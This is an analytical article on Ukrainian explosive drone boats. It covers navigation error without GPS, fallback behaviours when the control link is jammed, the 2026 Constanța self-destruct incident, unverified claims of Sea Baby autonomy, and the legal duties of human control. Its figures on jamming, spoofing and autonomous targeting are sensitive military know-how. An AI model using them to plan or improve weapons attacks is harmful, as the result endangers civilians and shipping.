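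Less is public about jammers on warships. The crew whose drone was chasing the *Ivan Khurs* lost video and control about a hundred metres from the ship. A jammer on the ship could explain this, as could gunfire hitting the drone's antenna.

### One degree off course

A boat without a position fix can still hold a heading, but it can't tell whether the heading is taking it to the right place. If its compass is wrong by a steady one degree, then after 100 km the boat is

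100 km × sin 1° ≈ 1.7 km

to one side of its line. At 22 knots the run takes about two and a half hours, and a steady one-knot current across the route would push the boat another 4.6 km sideways in that time.

An error of 1.7 km hardly matters in the open sea, but it is enough to miss a harbour entrance a few hundred metres wide. Even with no current, the boat would need a heading accurate to about 0.06 degrees to arrive within 100 metres of a chosen point after 100 km. An ordinary small-boat compass is far less accurate than that.

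Inertial sensors help for a short time. The software has to add up acceleration twice to get a distance, so a small constant error grows with the square of time. For a cheap accelerometer that is wrong by 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, the position error is

- ½ × 0.01 × 60² = 18 metres after one minute;
- 1.8 km after ten minutes;
- 65 km after an hour.

Such a sensor can cover a brief interruption but not a whole crossing. Measuring the boat's speed through the water works better over long periods because the error grows only in proportion to the distance travelled, but this method can't detect currents. Airliners' inertial navigation units drift by only about a nautical mile an hour, but they would add a lot to the price of a boat that is destroyed when it attacks.

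When the coast is visible, a camera can help locate the boat. If the software recognises two landmarks and measures the direction to each, the boat's position is where the lines from the landmarks along those directions cross. A one-degree error in the direction of a landmark 10 km away shifts its line by about 175 metres, however long the boat has been at sea. Each sighting therefore removes the position error that the other sensors have built up.

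Navigating by landmarks with a camera works only within sight of land. In perfectly clear air, a camera half a metre above the water could see the highest mountains of Crimea, which are about 1,500 metres high, from 140 km away. A ten-metre bluff would be visible only within about 14 km. A boat in the middle of the Black Sea has no landmarks to recognise, but boats mostly need precision near a coast.

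Aircraft already navigate this way. Iryna Terekh, head of the Ukrainian long-range drone and missile maker Fire Point, said the company's weapons compare the view with a map to make a final correction, according to UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian team that began testing a similar system in Ukraine to let a drone continue its mission when every radio and navigation signal is jammed. Both systems use views of roads and fields from above, whereas a boat's camera shows a thin strip of land on the horizon. No public test shows a Ukrainian boat navigating this way.

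Even if one did, the software would take over only the steering. The harder decisions arise when the crew can't communicate with the boat.

### What the boat does when nobody answers

Engineers have to choose the fallback behaviour before launch. There are five main options, and each of them can go wrong.

| Fallback behaviour | What it requires | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and drift | Nothing | Russia recovers the boat, or a merchant ship runs into it |
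| Return | A position fix and enough fuel | An armed boat approaches friendly shores, or the wrong shore if its position is false |
| Continue to a stored point | A position fix | Something else may be there by the time the boat arrives |
| Continue against a marked ship | Target lock | The lock may slip to another ship, and nobody can call the boat off |
| Self-destruct | A timer or another trigger | The charge explodes wherever the boat happens to be |

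The designers also have to decide how long the boat should wait before treating the link as lost. The connection dropped repeatedly on the way to the *Ivan Khurs*, so boats programmed to explode at the first gap would never have got there. But during an attack at 42 knots, a boat travels 216 metres in ten seconds of waiting. A sensible program would probably set a longer wait for the crossing than for the final run. It might also combine several behaviours, such as holding the route for an hour, then turning back, and exploding if no command has come by morning.

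The makers don't publish these settings. They matter often, because most boats don't sink anything. RUSI's *Uncrewed Platforms Have Been Critical to Ukraine’s Success in the Black Sea* puts Ukraine's losses at about ten boats for every kill. Gunfire and aircraft presumably account for many of these, but when a boat loses its link and stays afloat, the settings affect where it ends up.

The boat that washed up in Crimea in September 2022 may have belonged to the SBU's first group, which set off for Sevastopol that month and failed because Starlink didn't work near the peninsula. If so, its fallback behaviour amounted to drifting ashore, which gave Russia a close look at the design. The SBU has since had a strong reason to fit reliable self-destruct systems. Newsday's version of the Associated Press report describes those on the 2025 Sea Baby as "multilayered", which presumably means they have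 several independent triggers, and says they are intended to prevent capture.

According to one account of the Greek findings, self-destruction failed altogether on the boat off Lefkada. It is unclear how dangerous the boat was. Greek military specialists found detonators but no explosives, according to The Maritime Executive, whereas *Na Lefkadi se je pojavil skrivnostni morski dron*, an article on the Slovenian site 24ur.com, relays Greek reports of a barrel with about 100 kg of explosives. The foreman of the port workers who helped to move the boat told reporters that two of its three bow sensors were broken. He concluded that it had hit something and then lost control, which is possible, but the sensors may equally have broken in the cave. He was also convinced that the boat worked autonomously, apparently because he had seen what looked like GPS equipment and batteries, but a piloted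 boat needs those too.

### Four boats lost near Sevastopol

A much better documented case began a month later. On 5 June 2026 a Ukrainian boat exploded in Constanța, Romania's largest port. Romania's defence minister sent Ukraine 14 questions, and Ministerul Apărării Naționale's *Comunicat de presă* (2026), a statement by his ministry, combines the answers with Romania's own record:

1. On the afternoon of 4 June, the Ukrainian navy lost contact with four Sargan-3000 boats near Sevastopol, about 250 km from the Romanian coast. They were heading for the eastern Black Sea.
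2. The navy never regained contact and had no control over where the boats went.
3. At 06:20 the next morning, Romania's naval command learned of a floating object near berth 78 in Constanța.
4. At 09:54 the Ukrainian navy warned Romania that the boats would destroy themselves and passed on the programmed time window. Without a link, it couldn't cancel the command.
5. The boat in the port exploded at 10:27, after the authorities had cleared the area. Nobody was hurt.
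6. The other three exploded too, one just outside the port and two far out at sea.

*MApN confirmă* (2026), an article on the Romanian news site Realitatea, gives times for the other explosions. A merchant ship's crew saw two at 10:45, and border police saw one at 11:05. All four boats therefore exploded within about 40 minutes of one another, despite being far apart. Their timing and Ukraine's ability to tell Romania the window for the explosions in advance both strongly suggest that the boats used timers.

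Ukraine called Russian electronic warfare the most likely cause. Marica's *Constanța Port drone explosion* reports that the navy's first statement mentioned only one boat. Nobody outside the two governments appears to have checked the technical explanation.

The boat's engine must have been running for much of the night, although MarineLink's *Maritime Drone Self-Detonates in Constanta Port* (2026), a Reuters report, uses the word "drifted". Even if the navy lost contact at noon, the boat covered 250 km in little more than 18 hours, an average of over 7 knots. Black Sea currents are rarely much faster than one knot, and wind would not make up the difference.

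The boat had also been heading east but ended up in the west, so it can't just have held its last course. A programmed return could explain the turn, and false navigation signals, known as spoofing, could explain why it missed home. If spoofing makes a boat's receiver place it 50 km too far east, the autopilot will steer it to a point 50 km west of where it should stop. Damaged steering is another possibility. The boats did not all travel equally far, although they were of the same type and were lost on the same afternoon. The two that exploded far out were still roughly 130 to 160 km from Constanța.

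A timer explains the explosion in the Romanian port far better than a target-seeking program does. The boat lay at the berth for around four hours without attacking anything, then exploded at about the same time as boats in the open sea. The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Blames Jamming as Drone Strays into Romanian Port and Explodes* (2026) mentions speculation that automated targeting had drawn the boat to energy infrastructure, since it stopped about 500 metres from an oil terminal.

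*Constanța 2026* (2026), an opinion piece in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, repeats another theory, in which Russia took over the boat and steered it 7 km through the port. The piece calls this unconfirmed speculation. A takeover would require Russia to break into the control system, which is much harder than blocking it.

The explosion hit a ship and buildings of the maritime rescue agency, and only luck kept the damage small. Adevărul reported that 900 tonnes of ammonium nitrate lay 4 km away. The authorities moved more than 1,000 people off nearby beaches.

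Romania has asked Ukraine to program all its boats to destroy themselves in a safe area, outside Romania's zones of interest. This only works if the boat's computer has the correct position. A boat that has lost satellite navigation could explode in the wrong place while its computer showed it safely out at sea. A shorter timer would be more dependable, but it would destroy boats that might have reconnected.

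Self-destruction, usually considered a safety feature, worked here like an attack that goes ahead unless someone stops it. No software picked a target, but nobody could prevent the self-destruction, which was the most consequential event of the mission.

### The claim that Sea Babies "operate autonomously"

Military Times made a much bolder claim about the Sea Baby in July 2026, without citing a source. It said crews mostly steer the boat remotely, but its software lets it "operate autonomously" if Russia jams or weakens the link.

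The article does give sources for the details around the claim, crediting Forbes for the small attack drones, the rockets and the fibre-optic cables, and the SBU for the boat's range. Most parts of the claim also appeared in coverage of the SBU's October 2025 unveiling. The Associated Press reported AI-assisted friend-or-foe targeting, UNB reported remote piloting from a van, and FW-MAG described automatic detection and tracking, but as a feature of the machine gun. None of these accounts describes a boat that keeps operating by itself under jamming.

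RUSI's commentary comes closest to the missing part. It reports clear signs that Ukraine is exploring automation for the "last mile" of an attack, where jamming may interrupt communications. That doesn't show that the capability works on a boat in service. The Military Times sentence may have merged these ideas, or its Kyiv-based correspondent may have heard the claim from someone she couldn't name, and readers can't tell which.

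It helps to ask which functions the claim could cover.

| Function | What would have to work without a link | Public evidence for the Sea Baby |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | An autopilot with a position fix | Little, but very plausible |
| Target search | Recognition software | The SBU's claim about friend-or-foe targeting |
| Target choice | A rule that settles on one ship | None |
| Final approach | Target lock connected to the steering | None |
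| Firing the charge | A contact fuse | Little, but simple to build |
| Firing the gun | A program that decides when to shoot | None |

The wording could describe anything from following a stored route during an outage to finding and sinking a frigate unaided, and the more modest reading is safer. The same article calls the boats "autonomous vessels" when describing drone launches from them near Russian positions, where "autonomous" seems to mean only "uncrewed".

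What happened to other boats is also a reason for caution. Jamming apparently ended the mission of the four Sargans, a type that had entered service only two months earlier. They are navy boats, so they don't show what the SBU's software can do. The Lefkada boat may be more relevant. *A 'Wandering Cossack' in the Mediterranean* (Schrijver, 2026) recounts that the naval analyst H I Sutton identified it as a Kozak Mamay, a type the SBU has used against Russian naval targets. If he is right, a boat of a type used by the SBU ended up circling in a cave, but it was a different model and may have had a mechanical fault.

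### Keeping the pilot connected

To counter jamming, Ukraine has put at least as much visible effort into making the link between boat and operator harder to break as into handing decisions to software.

Most simply, a boat can carry several links. RUSI reports that observers have seen both Starlink and Kymeta equipment on the boats, and by 2024 the SBU was using three interconnected systems. If jamming blocked each of three links 20% of the time, independently of the others, it would block all three at once in

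0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

of cases. The real figure must be higher, because a hit on the electronics or a strong jammer beside a harbour can affect every link together.

Relay aircraft can connect a boat to its operators without satellites. A boat's antenna one metre above the water can reach a 30-metre mast on the shore from only about 27 km away, because the curve of the Earth blocks the signal. With a relay drone at 3,000 metres, the distance rises to roughly 230 km. The Magura V5's manufacturer lists an airborne repeater among the boat's communication options, though it is unclear how often crews use one. A relay has to stay in the air for hours and is a target for jamming and missiles.

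Russia is considering the same methods. The Strategist's *Copying Ukraine, Russia has begun using uncrewed boats at sea* (2026) describes a proposal on a Russian drone channel to control attack boats near hostile shores through chains of relays. Russian developers were also reportedly testing a river boat controlled through a fibre-optic cable. A cable makes sense on the Dnipro, but not for reaching Novorossiysk, which is over 500 km by sea from the Ukrainian-held coast.

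Crews can also prepare for a particular jammer. Group 13's commander said his unit assesses the threats at each facility and equips the boat accordingly. He gave no examples, but preparing could mean adding a different satellite terminal or choosing an approach that avoids the strongest jamming. Another option is to destroy the jammers first, as the Black Sea Legion tried to do on the gas platforms.

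Samuel Bendett, an American analyst of Russian military technology, told The Strategist that official figures usually give a system two to three months before it may become vulnerable to countermeasures. That is slower than on land, where countermeasures can appear within days or weeks. A navy that can keep replacing its links every few months has less need to let the boat decide for itself, but each new link has to be ready before the enemy can jam the old one.

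### How old is the last human decision?

Jamming is the strongest reason to hand control to the boat. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10 to 20% to around 70 to 80%, so that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. The study covered mostly aerial drones, so the figures probably don't apply exactly to boats. But the incentive is greater at sea, since a Magura costs about $250,000 and may spend many hours reaching a target. Longer crossings add to the incentive because they tire the remote crew and give Russia more time to break the link.

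However, a boat without a link could mistake a merchant ship or other vessel for its target, and nobody could call it off. Even software that tests well would raise mostly false alarms on a busy shipping route. How serious these problems are depends largely on how long ago a person last looked at the target. The table assumes that the boat travels at 42 knots for the two shorter distances and 22 knots for the longer ones, and that the other ship moves at 15 knots.

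| Distance to target when the link fails | Time until arrival | How far the other ship can move |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 23 seconds | 180 m |
| 5 km | about 4 minutes | 1.8 km |
| 50 km | about 74 minutes | 34 km |
| 250 km | about 6 hours | 170 km |

If the link fails 500 metres from a warship the pilot has already marked, very little can change before impact, so letting the boat finish the attack seems hard to object to, provided its lock on the target holds. If the link fails 50 km away, the target could have left by the time the boat arrives, or a ferry that was beyond the horizon could be alongside it. A boat that carries on would then have to find the ship again by itself, which is more like making a new decision than carrying out the pilot's.

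Ukrainian specialists who spoke to UNN in 2026 expected people to stay involved. One said he didn't think the operator would disappear in the short or even medium term. A drone that flew 200 km on its own might make an error on the way and endanger friendly forces or civilians. Terekh said a human should make the final decision, and the military analyst Oleksii Hetman said the software compares pictures without understanding the situation as an operator does.

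They were discussing aerial drones and missiles. The specialist who warned about the 200 km flight also described an operator guiding a drone to the right area, where it searches for and identifies the target by itself. So even if "the operator will remain", they may never see what the drone attacks. Terekh said her company uses both human approval and human supervision, but supervision ends as soon as the link fails.

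No public Ukrainian rule appears to require a person to approve each attack, and Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon on which to base one. Classified orders may well be stricter. CSIS found that commanders keep engagement decisions with people, and that even their long-term plans for autonomy do the same. But this is a practice, which a commander under pressure can change more easily than a law.

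International law applies either way. Ukraine and Russia are both parties to the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57, people planning an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. These detailed rules mainly protect civilians on land. For ships, the San Remo Manual of 1994, a non-binding restatement by lawyers and naval experts, sets out similar precautions, including cancelling an attack once it becomes apparent that collateral damage would be excessive.

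The duty to cancel is hard to apply after link loss because nothing about the target then "becomes apparent" to anyone. The better reading is that the commander has to take precautions earlier. Before launch, the commander has to consider what might change after the last human decision and limit the boat accordingly, for example with a time limit, a small attack area or a rule that it ends the attack if it loses the marked ship. One could argue instead that the duty no longer applies, as with a missile that nobody can recall, but it would be odd if a commander could escape the duty by sending a boat that was likely to lose its link.

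Such limits have a precedent in the Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines, which banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. It also banned torpedoes that stayed dangerous after missing. The Sargans off Romania remained dangerous for at least 16 hours, though lawyers could argue about whether either ban covers explosive boats.
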